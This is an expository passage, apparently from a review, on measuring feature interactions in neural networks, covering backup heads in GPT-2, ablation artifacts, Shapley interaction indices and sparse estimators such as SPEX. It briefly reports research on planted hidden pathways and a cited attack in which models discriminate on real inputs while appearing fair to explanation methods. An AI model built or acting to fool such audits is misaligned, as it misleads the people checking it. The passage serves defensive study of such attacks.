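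The function f = xy computes AND for features that are 0 or 1. When both features are on, the slope with respect to each is 1, so a first-order estimate predicts that ablating both will lower f by 2, when the true drop is 1. When both are off, each slope is 0, so the estimate predicts no gain from switching both on, when the true gain is 1. For OR, f = x + y − xy, both slopes are 0 when both features are on, so each feature looks irrelevant.

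For smooth functions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues give the contrast exactly as the two changes multiplied by the second derivatives, averaged over the region between the four runs. The contrast is small if either activation hardly changes or the model is nearly linear in that region. This explains why prompts that differ by one word produce so little disagreement between the two directions of patching.

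The missing terms can matter in practice. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) used gradients to choose the 16 neurons in Llama 3.2 (3B) that should most increase the logit of a correct French translation. When they changed a sample of these neurons one at a time, some neurons lowered the logit instead. When they changed pairs from different layers, the best setting used a different strength for each neuron. Their method recalculates the gradient after every adjustment, so it can account for some of these interactions.

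### Self-repair in GPT-2 small

The sentences about Mary and John are examples of a task called indirect object identification. Gong and colleagues zero-ablated GPT-2 small's three primary heads and eight documented backup heads, singly and in groups, and measured the damage to performance on this task.

| Heads ablated | Margin of the right name | Joint damage | Sum of single damages |
|---|---|---|---|
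| None | 2.57 | – | – |
| 3 primary heads | 2.29 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 8 backup heads | 2.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All 11 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 0.67 |

If we treat each group as one feature, the four margins form a four-run test, with I = 2.57 − 2.29 − 2.27 + 1.27 = −0.72. The negative sign means that the groups can substitute for each other.

The joint damage from all 11 heads exceeds the sum of their single damages by 0.63. This is not the interaction of any one pair. It is the total over every set of two or more of the 11 heads, which comes to 2,036 interaction terms, only 55 of them for pairs. The table lets us divide the total into −0.02 among the primary heads, −0.07 among the backups, and 0.72 between the two groups. (These are excess damages, so their signs are the reverse of I.)

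Heimersheim and Nanda expect backups to make up for only part of a loss. They cite a study where the figure was about 70%, so ablation would still detect the original component. Here the compensation was closer to 90%. The primary heads directly contributed 2.52 to the margin, but removing them lowered it by only 0.28. The backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the model's other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the compensation among the heads therefore came from outside the documented list. To check that the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the primary heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, and the margin fell by a further 0.57.

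### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

Testing all combinations of 11 heads would take 2,048 runs per input, and a researcher usually doesn't know which heads are backups. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a known primary set of heads. It measures how much ablating each remaining head changes the model's predicted probabilities, first in the intact model and then with the primary set removed. The head's score is the increase in this effect from the first measurement to the second.

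They justify the method with two propositions. The first is that measurements on the intact model cannot always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. Let q be 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it isn't, and let b be the activity of a backup. Suppose the output is q + (1−q)b, which is an OR rule. In the intact model q is 1, so the output doesn't depend on b. The slope of the output with respect to b and the effect of ablating the backup are both zero, as they would be for an irrelevant component. Removing the primary set distinguishes the two even if they have the same activation, because the output then equals b and depends only on the backup.

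The other proposition shows that the comparison measures the sum of a candidate head's interactions with the primary set. The damage from ablating any set of heads is the sum of the interaction terms for all its subsets, counting a single head's own effect as a term. If we subtract the damage from ablating the primary set alone from the damage from ablating it together with the candidate, every term without the candidate cancels. Subtracting the candidate's own effect then leaves only its interactions with the primary heads. With three primary heads, these are three pair terms, three three-way terms and one four-way term.

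For the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small, the method needs 283 runs per input beyond the intact one, while testing each candidate with each primary head needs 567. The drawback is that the terms can cancel, so a head with no growth may still have interactions. The higher-order terms added little in this circuit, since a ranking based on pairs alone was nearly as good.

Gong and colleagues measure the quality of a ranking by the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Conditional co-ablation achieved 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best attribution method that used only the intact model and 0.5 for guessing. Mean, resampled and random replacements gave 0.961 to 0.974, so the result did not depend on zero ablation. But because only eight of the 141 candidates were backups, even a good ranking places some other heads near the top,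 and the first eight heads included four of the documented backups.

The gap between 0.941 and 0.665 overstates the advantage of ablation, because the gradient method that scored 0.665 was applied without knowledge of which heads were primary. When Gong and colleagues applied the same method before and after removing the primary heads and took the difference, it reached 0.938. Comparing gradients at two states recovers some of the product term that a single gradient omits.

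Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracked that of the primary heads, without any intervention, scored 0.93, nearly as good as conditional co-ablation. However, the top eight heads in this ranking were a poor substitute for the documented backups. When Gong and colleagues removed each set together with the primaries, the resulting margins differed by 1.79 on average, compared with 0.99 for heads chosen by conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for randomly chosen heads.

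Removing any three important heads might disturb the model enough to expose the same backups. To test this, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the primary set in damage to task performance, change in the output probabilities and depth in the network. When these sets replaced the primary set, the ranking scored about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

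Layer normalisation is another possible explanation. When an ablation makes the total activation smaller, this rescaling step amplifies everything that remains, so other heads can seem to gain importance without responding to the ablation. Gong and colleagues repeated the test with the scaling factors frozen at their values from the intact run. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, while the other heads' growth fell below zero on average, and the ranking score rose from 0.941 to 0.983. Normalisation accounts for some of the growth but not for the difference between backups and other heads.

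The documented labels favour the method somewhat, because earlier researchers found the eight backup heads by removing the primary heads. To check this, Gong and colleagues used only the intact model to build a second list of five dormant heads, and the method scored 0.983 on it. The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across four kinds of primary set, the correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried out averaged only 0.12.

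The label "backup" is also imprecise for individual heads. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched in activations from prompts with different names instead of zeros, three of the eight documented backup heads had about the same effect with or without the primary heads. Another lowered the margin by 0.36 when the primary heads were present and raised it by 0.24 when they were removed.

Heads outside a circuit can also lower the margin when the circuit is corrupted. The documented circuit for this task has 26 heads, and corrupting all of them lowers the margin by about 4.8. Corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowers it by 3.7. The other 118 heads add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact but subtract 1.08 when it is corrupted. The contrast between the circuit and the rest of the model is therefore +2.52, which has the opposite sign to the contrast between the primary heads and their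 backups.

### Interactions at full and half strength

Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Structure is not mechanism*, looked for interactions among parts of the weights. In a feed-forward layer, each row of the final weight matrix produces one number of the layer's output. A few "high-gain" rows produce far larger numbers than the rest. The researchers set one such row to zero in each of 22 models, some trained on text and others on DNA.

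Ablating a row changed the model's loss by anywhere from −0.8% to +699%. The researchers had also used the weights to calculate each row's spectral concentration, which measures how much of the row's influence lies in a single direction. Concentration had almost no correlation with the damage from ablation (rank correlation 0.07). With only 22 models, a moderate relation is still possible (the 95% interval runs from −0.39 to 0.51), but concentration clearly cannot replace an ablation.

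In the DNA model DNABERT-2, removing one row raised the loss by 0.022 and removing another raised it by 0.006. Removing both raised it by 2.040, so the interaction, meaning the increase beyond the sum of the two separate effects, was +2.01. Halving the rows instead of removing them gave an interaction of only +0.05.

If the interaction were a product of the two changes, halving both would divide it by four, to about 0.50. The measured value is a tenth of that. Most of the interaction therefore appears somewhere between half and full strength, perhaps because the model breaks down when it loses both rows. Tzanakakis and colleagues warn that full ablation can push a model into nonlinear failure.

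The half-strength interaction isn't just noise, though. They also ablated many combinations of ten rows and fitted two models, one with only additive effects and one that also included pair terms. On held-out combinations, pair terms raised the share of variance explained from 52% to 89% at half strength, and from 58% to 79% at full strength. The same two rows had the largest pair term at both strengths.

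In tests on three rows in one layer of the language model SmolLM2-1.7B, the interaction between one pair of rows did little to predict the interaction between another. Removing row 227, 161 or 749 alone raised the loss by 698.9%, 287.2% and 2.2%, respectively.

| Rows removed | Rise in loss | Sum of single rises | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 866.6% | 986.1% | −119.5 |
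| 227 and 749 | 772.9% | 701.1% | +71.8 |
| 161 and 749 | 2.1% | 289.4% | −287.3 |

Removing row 749 almost completely cancels the damage from removing row 161, so row 749 seems to do harm only when row 161 is missing. This interaction is neither redundancy nor an AND. Since a programming error could produce the same pattern, Tzanakakis and colleagues repeated the measurements with separate code and got identical values. They don't propose a mechanism.

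### Removing an interaction from the activations

In the tests so far, researchers remove features and infer the interaction from the output. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, instead calculate an interaction inside the model's activations and remove only that. For example, a prompt says that an event is scheduled between January 13 and March 13, and that this is the same length of time as between May 13 and a date the model must complete. The correct month is July. In general, the answer for months A, B and C is C + (B − A), wrapping from December to January.

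They run the model on combinations of the three months and record the activation at the last token. Averaging over the other months gives the part that depends on A alone, h_A, and the part that depends on B alone, h_B. The interaction between A and B is what remains of their joint average:

h_AB = (average activation for given A and B) − (overall average) − h_A − h_B.

This is the deviation that geneticists calculate for two loci, except it is a list of numbers instead of one trait value. The three-way term, h_ABC, is what remains after subtracting the average, the three single terms and the three pair terms.

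To test whether Llama-3.1-8B uses a term, Arora and colleagues subtract it from the last token's activation at one layer and let the model continue. Without this change, the correct month is among the model's top three predictions for 85% of prompts. Removing h_AB lowers accuracy most at layers 15 to 17 of 32, where the model seems to be using the interval between the first two months. From about layer 18, removing h_ABC lowers accuracy instead, and by then this term varies with the answer.

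The reverse test kept only the overall average and one interaction term. After layer 17, the model was more accurate with only the average and h_ABC than with its full activation. This makes it unlikely that removing h_ABC did damage just because it disturbed the model.

The terms for B with C and for C with A show that observation alone can mislead. Both vary in an orderly way with the difference between their two months, and in the early layers they looked much like h_AB, but removing either hardly changed the model's accuracy at any layer. Control experiments suggest that this kind of order can arise simply because the two months appear in the same prompt.

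Such a pair term is still an average over the chosen prompts, so a different mix of months would change it. The researchers also altered only the last token, and the model can sometimes rebuild lost information from earlier tokens. If removing the term early has little effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need it.

### States the model never meets

All of these tests can put the model into a state that no input produces, and its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that this is hard to avoid. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Patching the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc,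 about 1.41r from the centre.

They prove that, for almost any shape of natural activations, some patches will land outside it. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, where every combination of natural values is itself natural. The objection is especially serious for interactions because the contrast depends on the two states with only one feature on, and both are unnatural if the features always occur together.

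Grant and colleagues consider a departure from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway that the model never uses on real inputs, because the intervention may then produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Whether the departure matters also depends on the claim. If Gong and colleagues want to know what the model does after losing three heads, the altered state is what they are studying. The departure becomes a problem if they use the result to explain how the intact model works.

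As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues train interventions with a penalty that keeps activations closer to natural ones. The penalty reduces all departures from natural activations, including harmless ones, and they present it as a first step.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers can detect the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways do nothing on any test prompt but can become active when an intervention pushes the model into an unusual state. By switching the pathways off, they could tell exactly which interventions had succeeded because of them.

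Distance from natural activations was a poor warning sign that an intervention was not working properly. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those that worked properly.

Liu and Chen's test repeats the intervention while forcing each neuron in the later layers to stay within the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same answer. If much of the model's preference for that answer disappears, the intervention probably relied on something abnormal. When the planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, the test ranked a wrong-mechanism success above a genuine one 82–100% of the time. When every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to 39–70% in the three larger models. A variant that also checks combinations did better in most cases, but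 not reliably.

In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one set-up, where Liu and Chen trained the intervention to change the answer without using the directions that normally carry it. That set-up is designed to find wrong mechanisms, so the 30% figure is little evidence of how often this dependence occurs in ordinary patching.

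These results are encouraging for single interventions in the older models, but less so for tests of interactions. When only one of two inseparable features is on, every value in the state can be ordinary even though the combination is unusual. Liu and Chen's test is worst at detecting this kind of state.

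## Computing Shapley interaction indices

A four-run test measures the interaction between two features against one background. A Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of the test's results with different subsets of the other features switched off. To compute one, a researcher must decide how to weight the subsets and what switching a feature off means, and either decision can change the sign of the index.

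### Weighting the subsets

Let v(S) be the value function's output when the features in the subset S are present and the rest of the n features are absent. For now, suppose that an absent feature takes a fixed baseline value such as zero. If T is a subset of the features other than i and j, the pair's contrast given T is

Δ(T) = v(T∪{i,j}) − v(T∪{i}) − v(T∪{j}) + v(T).

Δ(T) is the interaction contrast with the features in T on and all the others off. The indices for pairs are weighted averages of Δ(T) that differ only in their weights. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives the formulas. Here t is the number of features in T.

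| Index | Weight on Δ(T) | Equivalent way of drawing T at random |
|---|---|---|
| Möbius term | 1 if T is empty, otherwise 0 | T is always empty |
| Banzhaf | 1/2ⁿ⁻² | Toss a fair coin for each other feature |
| Shapley | t!(n−t−2)!/(n−1)! | Pick a size, all sizes being equally likely, then a subset of that size |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 2·t!(n−t−1)!/n! | Shuffle all n features and take those that come before both i and j |
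| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 6(t+1)!(n−t−1)!/(n+1)! | As for Shapley, but with middle sizes more likely |

The order of an explanation is the size of the largest interaction that gets a score, so an explanation of order 2 has scores only for single features and pairs.

Geneticists call the Möbius term single-reference epistasis, with the wild type as the baseline. They call the Banzhaf index background-averaged epistasis and can compute it by rescaling the Walsh–Hadamard transform. For the two mutations in the PDZ domain, the contrast was −0.70 with the normal ligand, which is the Möbius term, and 0.96 with the mutated ligand. The Banzhaf index is the average of the two contrasts, 0.13. With only three features, the Shapley and Faith-Shap indices are also 0.13, but the Shapley–Taylor index is −0.15 because it gives two thirds of the weight to the contrast with the normal ligand.

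### A product of three features

Take f = ABC at the input (1,1,1), with a baseline of zero. The value function is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. For the pair A and B, T can be empty or contain C:

Δ(∅) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0,

Δ({C}) = v(ABC) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(C) = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

The other two pairs give the same values.

| Index | Weight on Δ(∅) | Weight on Δ({C}) | Each pair | Each single feature | Sum of all six scores |
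|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius term | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 9/4 |
| Shapley | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/2 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/6 | 1 |

The pairwise Möbius terms are zero because the whole effect is in the three-way term, which is 1. A search that computed only pairwise contrasts at the baseline would detect no interaction.

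Faith-Shap gives A a score of −1/6, even though switching on A never lowers the output, because it chooses its scores to approximate the value function. The scores of the single features and pairs in a subset should sum to a value as close as possible to v for that subset, and the sum must equal v when all the features are present or all are absent. Let s be the score of each single feature and p the score of each pair. The full set requires 3s + 3p = 1, so p = 1/3 − s. The approximation is then s for a single feature and 2s + p = s + 1/3 for two features, but the correct value is 0 in both cases. With three features, the two sizes of subset have equal weight, so s should minimise s² + (s + 1/3)². This gives s = −1/6 and p = 1/2.

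Under Shapley–Taylor, the same sum correctly predicts 0 for single features but incorrectly predicts 1/3 for two features. Its total squared error is twice that of Faith-Shap. A negative single-feature score under Faith-Shap can therefore be a correction for pair scores that would otherwise make the prediction too high, and doesn't show that the feature lowers the output.

The indices diverge further as the number of features in the product grows.

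| Pair score for a product of n features | Formula | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf | 1/2ⁿ⁻² | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| Shapley | 1/(n−1) | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Shapley–Taylor, order 2 | 2/(n(n−1)) | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 6/(n(n+1)) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

In a product, the contrast is 1 when all the other features are on and 0 otherwise. Each score in the table is therefore also the weight that the index gives to the intact input, which is the background of the four-run test in the previous section. With ten features, even the Shapley index gives that background only 11% of the weight, so a pair that interacts strongly on the intact input can have a score near zero.

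### The axioms

Lloyd Shapley's original formula, from 1953, divides a total among individual players. Four conditions single it out, and they extend to interactions as follows:

- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two value functions are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- Symmetry: two features that affect v in the same way get the same scores.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes v has a score of zero, alone and in every interaction.
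- Efficiency: all the scores up to the chosen order add up to v(all features) − v(∅).

When pairs of features also have scores, many indices satisfy all four conditions, so each index needs a further requirement to make it unique. All the indices in the table below satisfy linearity, symmetry and dummy.

| Index | Efficiency | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | No | Recursion: a pair's score is the first feature's score with the second present, minus its score with the second absent |
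| Banzhaf | No | Recursion, starting from different single scores |
| Shapley–Taylor | Yes | Interaction distribution: a pure interaction among many features adds only to the scores of the highest order |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Faithfulness: the scores are the best weighted least-squares approximation to v |

Recursion is the regrouping that the first section used to explain the interaction contrast. Its drawback is that the Shapley scores in the example add up to 5/2, although the output only rises from 0 to 1. The single Shapley values already add up to 1, so the pair scores can't be shares of the same total. The single features scored zero under Shapley–Taylor because of interaction distribution. Tsai and colleagues also define a Faith-Banzhaf index, which weights every subset equally in the approximation and does not satisfy efficiency. At order 2, its pair scores equal those of the Banzhaf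 index.

Tsai and colleagues argue for Faith-Shap with the example of a project with up to 11 workers. One person alone achieves nothing. When two or more people work, each adds 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 units on average by failing to cooperate. For any two workers, the contrast is 1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 with one other person and −0.1 with two or more. These contrasts average to 0.10 under Shapley–Taylor, 0 under Shapley, −0.09 under Faith-Shap and −0.11 under Banzhaf. Tsai and colleagues think the right answer is about −0.1, the loss from each pair.

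That description fits large teams, but the first two workers do need each other, and Shapley–Taylor gives small teams more weight. The axioms don't determine which teams matter. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the contrasts separately for each size of T, so that readers can apply the weights they need.

### What an absent feature is

So far, an absent feature has taken a fixed baseline value. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three value functions. Let x be the input to explain and X a random input from the data.

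| Value function | v(S) | Value of an absent feature |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x_S, b) | Its value in a fixed reference input b |
| Marginal | E[f(x_S, X_rest)] | Its value in a random input, whatever the present features are |
| Conditional | E[f(X) given X_S = x_S] | Its value in a random input that matches x on the present features |

The marginal version is an average of baseline versions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, show that one can compute Shapley values separately for each reference input and then average them. Changing the reference inputs changes the comparison being explained. When they explained a model's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of death relative to the general population, his age and sex mattered most. When they compared him with other older men instead, his sex no longer mattered, his age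 mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more.

Many authors call marginal values "interventional" and conditional values "observational". The intervention here is on the model's inputs. For example, a researcher changes a patient's weight in the input but leaves blood pressure the same, though a real change in weight might well change the patient's blood pressure. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) uses "interventional" for a third option that accounts for such effects, which requires a causal model of the features. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone which value function a study used.

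A method's name can also mislead readers about which version it estimates. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that KernelSHAP, a popular estimator, starts from the conditional definition but assumes independent features when it samples, so it estimates the marginal version.

With enough data, a researcher could compute a conditional value function by averaging recorded outputs, without altering any inputs. A Shapley index that uses a conditional value function is therefore an observational method, like regression, even though its formula looks the same as that of an index that uses an interventional one.

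### Two features that are always equal

Suppose the binary features A and B are always equal in the data, so the only inputs are (0,0) and (1,1), and each occurs half the time. We explain the input (1,1). With only two features, T is always empty, so all the indices equal v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅).

For f = A + B, the average output is 1, so v(∅) = 1 under both the marginal and the conditional version. The conditional version computes v(A) by averaging over inputs where A is on. B is also on in those inputs, so v(A) = 2. By the same reasoning v(B) = 2, and the contrast is 2 − 2 − 2 + 1 = −1. In the marginal version, the other feature is on only half the time, so v(A) and v(B) are both 1.5, and the contrast is 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1 = 0.

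For f = AB, v(∅) is 1/2. The conditional contrast is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/2, and the marginal contrast is 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 1/2 = +1/2. The table also includes two more rules and a baseline of zero.

| Rule | Conditional | Marginal | Zero baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| AB (AND) | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A OR B | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| A alone, ignoring B | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

The conditional column is the same for AND, OR and a model that ignores B, because these three models give the same output on every input in the data. The values are negative because once we know one feature, the other adds no information. This redundancy is a property of the data, so the value would be negative for any model whose output was higher on (1,1) than on (0,0).

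The marginal column distinguishes the three rules, but only by running the model on (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur. Its value of 1/2 for AND is the average of two baseline contrasts, 1 for the reference (0,0) and 0 for the reference (1,1). Some methods draw each absent feature independently, which also allows the references (1,0) and (0,1). The average contrast for AND then falls to 1/4, so "marginal" needs a more exact definition when several features are absent.

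### Marginal or conditional values

Janzing and colleagues made the best-known argument for marginal values in 2020. As Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics recount in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), the argument rests on a distinction between real-world features and the numbers the model receives. A person's age may affect their income, but the number in the age field has no effect on the number in the income field. To measure how fixing one input changes the output, the researcher should therefore draw the other inputs independently of it. The last row of the table supports this, because the conditional version gives a nonzero interaction between A and B even though the model ignores B.

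Kumar and colleagues see problems with both options and call the choice a catch-22. Marginal values depend on inputs unlike any in the training data. If one feature is the product of two others, nearly every replacement breaks that relation, and the model's response to the resulting input may be irrelevant to what it has learned. They cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on real inputs but behave differently on the artificial inputs an explanation method generates. The explanation then makes these models look fair.

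Conditional values avoid those inputs, but they require an estimate of how the features depend on each other for every subset. They also change when someone adds a redundant column, even when the model's behaviour on the data stays the same. Kumar and colleagues show this for single features with a third feature, C, that always equals B, and the same steps work for pairs. Given C, learning B adds nothing, so Δ({C}) for A and B is zero, and their Shapley index is half of what it was without C.

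Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise. They fix the present inputs and draw the others as in the marginal version, but keep only the combinations that fall in a region Z where the data lie:

v(S) = E[f(X) given do(X_S = x_S) and X in Z].

Here "do" marks an intervention rather than an observation. In practice, a classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs determines what belongs to Z. Changes in the model's behaviour outside Z therefore do not affect the explanation, which in the experiments was also much less sensitive to correlations than conditional values were.

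In the always-equal example, however, the compromise gives the same results as the conditional value, including an interaction for the model that ignores B, because Z contains only (0,0) and (1,1). Suppose instead that A and B are equal only 90% of the time, with (1,0) and (0,1) occurring 5% of the time each. For f = AB, the marginal contrast is 0.45 and the conditional one is −0.35. The compromise gives 0.45 if Z includes the two rare combinations and −0.50 if it excludes them, so choosing where to draw the boundary of Z has replaced choosing between the two kinds of value.

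Watson thinks that no version is better in general. He recommends marginal values for finding out what a model has learned, even if that means testing impossible inputs such as teenage grandmothers. He recommends the other versions for questions about the system that produced the data. Sarpong and Commey take a similar position in their 2026 taxonomy. They say that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that marginal and conditional values agree only when the features are independent. They offer a ten-item checklist to help researchers report their choices.

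Janzing and colleagues seem to be right about how to measure the way a model combines two features, since conditional values can't distinguish AND from a model that ignores one of the features. Unrealistic inputs are still a concern, which is a reason to check how the model behaves on them and to give less weight to an interaction that exists only there.

### Estimating an index by sampling

Computing an index exactly requires evaluating v on all 2ⁿ subsets of the features, which is about a million for 20 features. Each evaluation takes one run of the model with a baseline, or one run per reference input with marginal values.

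Sampling is easy for a single pair. The researcher draws T at random with the probabilities of the chosen index, does the four runs, and averages the contrasts over many draws. The error depends on how much the contrasts vary and on the number of draws, not directly on the number of features. But scoring every pair this way with 1,000 features and 100 draws per pair would take about 200 million runs.

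Estimators that score all pairs at once therefore use each run for every pair, adding or subtracting its output according to which features were present. This saves runs but adds noise, because each estimate is a small difference between large sums. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on the variance for one common way of sampling subsets. For the Shapley index, the bound grows in proportion to the number of features, n, for pairs and to n² for triples. With ten times as many features, a researcher may need ten times as many runs to estimate pairs equally well, and a hundred times as many for triples.

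### Sparse methods

If only a few interactions are large, a well-designed set of runs can find them without scoring every candidate. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, write the value function as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each subset K of the features. The coefficient of K is

F(K) = average over all S of (−1)^|S∩K| · v(S),

where |S∩K| is the number of features that S and K share. For a pair, the Banzhaf index is 4F(K). The other indices also follow from the full set of coefficients.

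SPEX assumes that few coefficients are large and that each of these involves only a few features. It finds them in four steps:

1. Run the model on subsets chosen so that the coefficients add together in a few hundred groups. Since few are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the runs with certain features flipped from present to absent or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its interaction contains an odd number of the flipped features.
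3. Work out from the pattern of sign changes which features the interaction contains. SPEX does this with an error-correcting code, the kind of code that recovers messages from a noisy channel.
4. Subtract the interactions found so far and look again at the groups that contained more than one.

With 100 features, there are about 79 million possible interactions among up to five of them, and SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to search them, which is still a lot for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold by also using the hierarchy among interactions. In a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, when an interaction was among the largest, more than 80% of the interactions made by dropping one of its features were too. Decision trees are good at learning such hierarchies because they add one feature at a time. ProxySPEX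 fits an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs for random subsets of features, then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients were enough to describe the fitted trees well.

These assumptions determine what the methods can miss. An XOR pair has a large coefficient for the pair and none for either feature alone, so it has no hierarchy. SPEX can find it, but trees may not. In simulations by Butler and colleagues, trees did poorly on sparse functions without a hierarchy. An AND of ten features is a single Möbius term, but it has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal size, each about 0.001. Random subsets would contain all ten features only about once in 1,024 runs, so both methods would probably miss it.

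Kang and colleagues chose Fourier coefficients over Möbius terms because the coefficients are less sensitive to noise. Each coefficient is an average over all the outputs, so small errors stay small. A Möbius term adds and subtracts individual outputs, which can magnify errors.

The newest of these estimators, ProxySHAP, also begins by fitting trees. Thies and colleagues found a fast way to compute any of the standard indices exactly for a tree ensemble. The indices are linear, so the model's index is the trees' index plus the index of the difference between the model and the trees, which ProxySHAP can estimate by sampling. Across 54 datasets it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, the previous best methods. Many of the models for the tabular datasets were themselves trees, which might favour ProxySHAP, but it also had lower errors on other types of model.

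The sampling correction removes the bias of the trees but increases the noise. Thies and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 30 features, or when the number of runs is much larger than n for pairs or n² for triples. Without it, two features that never appear on the same path through any tree get a score of exactly zero, even if the model combines them.

### Results on language models

SPEX and ProxySPEX usually treat the words or sentences of a prompt as features and replace absent ones with a mask token. They therefore use a baseline value function, and a typical run masks half of the text. A common measure of success is faithfulness, which is the share of variance in the model's output that the recovered interactions predict on new random subsets. In tests on film reviews and on questions about long texts, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods that score only single features.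 ProxySPEX had a similar advantage with far fewer runs. High faithfulness shows that the interactions describe the model's response to partly masked text, but its response to intact text could differ.

Kang and colleagues compared some of the results with human annotations from a dataset of questions that require facts from several articles. Annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three marked sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are flat lists, which can't confirm how the model combines the items, and that the tests cover only a few datasets.

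A more direct test used an altered trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. There was no reason to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92% of the time. Single-word Shapley values pointed to the two occurrences of "trolley" as the cause. SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang et al., 2026) reports that replacing "trolley" with synonyms made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the error rate almost to zero.

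This is good evidence because synonyms leave a normal sentence, so the effect isn't an artifact of masking. It shows that the single-word explanation was incomplete. Establishing an interaction among all four words would also require replacing only "pulling" and "lever", in case those two cause the whole effect.

Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The value function was the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history, with the absent heads set to zero. They searched three groups of adjacent layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the model. In the first three layers, the heads' effects were mostly additive. In the later groups, interactions accounted for more of the variation, and most of these interactions were between heads in the same layer.

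The search could not have found interactions between distant layers because each group spanned only three layers. Also, once a few ablations reduce accuracy to chance, further ablations do not lower it any more, and this alone produces interactions. Some of the increase in later layers could come from this effect.

The interactions were useful for pruning. When Butler and colleagues removed attention heads from one group of layers, the model stayed more accurate if they chose the heads with ProxySPEX than if they used a lasso on single effects or the best of 5,000 random choices.

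Finding the most important heads may not require interactions, though. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates only the effects of individual heads. The method searched all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B for those that matter most in school mathematics problems. With 300 evaluations, it did about as well as ProxySPEX did with 500 evaluations on 96 heads. ProxySPEX had a tenth of its usual budget in this comparison, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better when ProxySPEX has its usual budget.

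## Checking for false positives and false negatives

A method for detecting interactions can report an interaction that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Researchers can count these errors only when they already know which interactions exist, so they test methods on small functions, simulated data and planted interactions.

### Five small models

In these models, A, B and C are features and f is the output. Features are on (1) or off (0), except in the last model.

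1. Stand-in: f = C, and C is on exactly when A and B are both on.
2. Backup: f = A OR B, and both features are on in every input.
3. Switch: f = AB(2C − 1). C is on half the time, independently of A and B, and determines whether A and B together raise or lower the output.
4. Unused AND: f = AB, and the two features never occur together.
5. Floor: f = max(0, A + B − 1), where A and B vary between 2 and 3 in the data, with a mean of 2.5.

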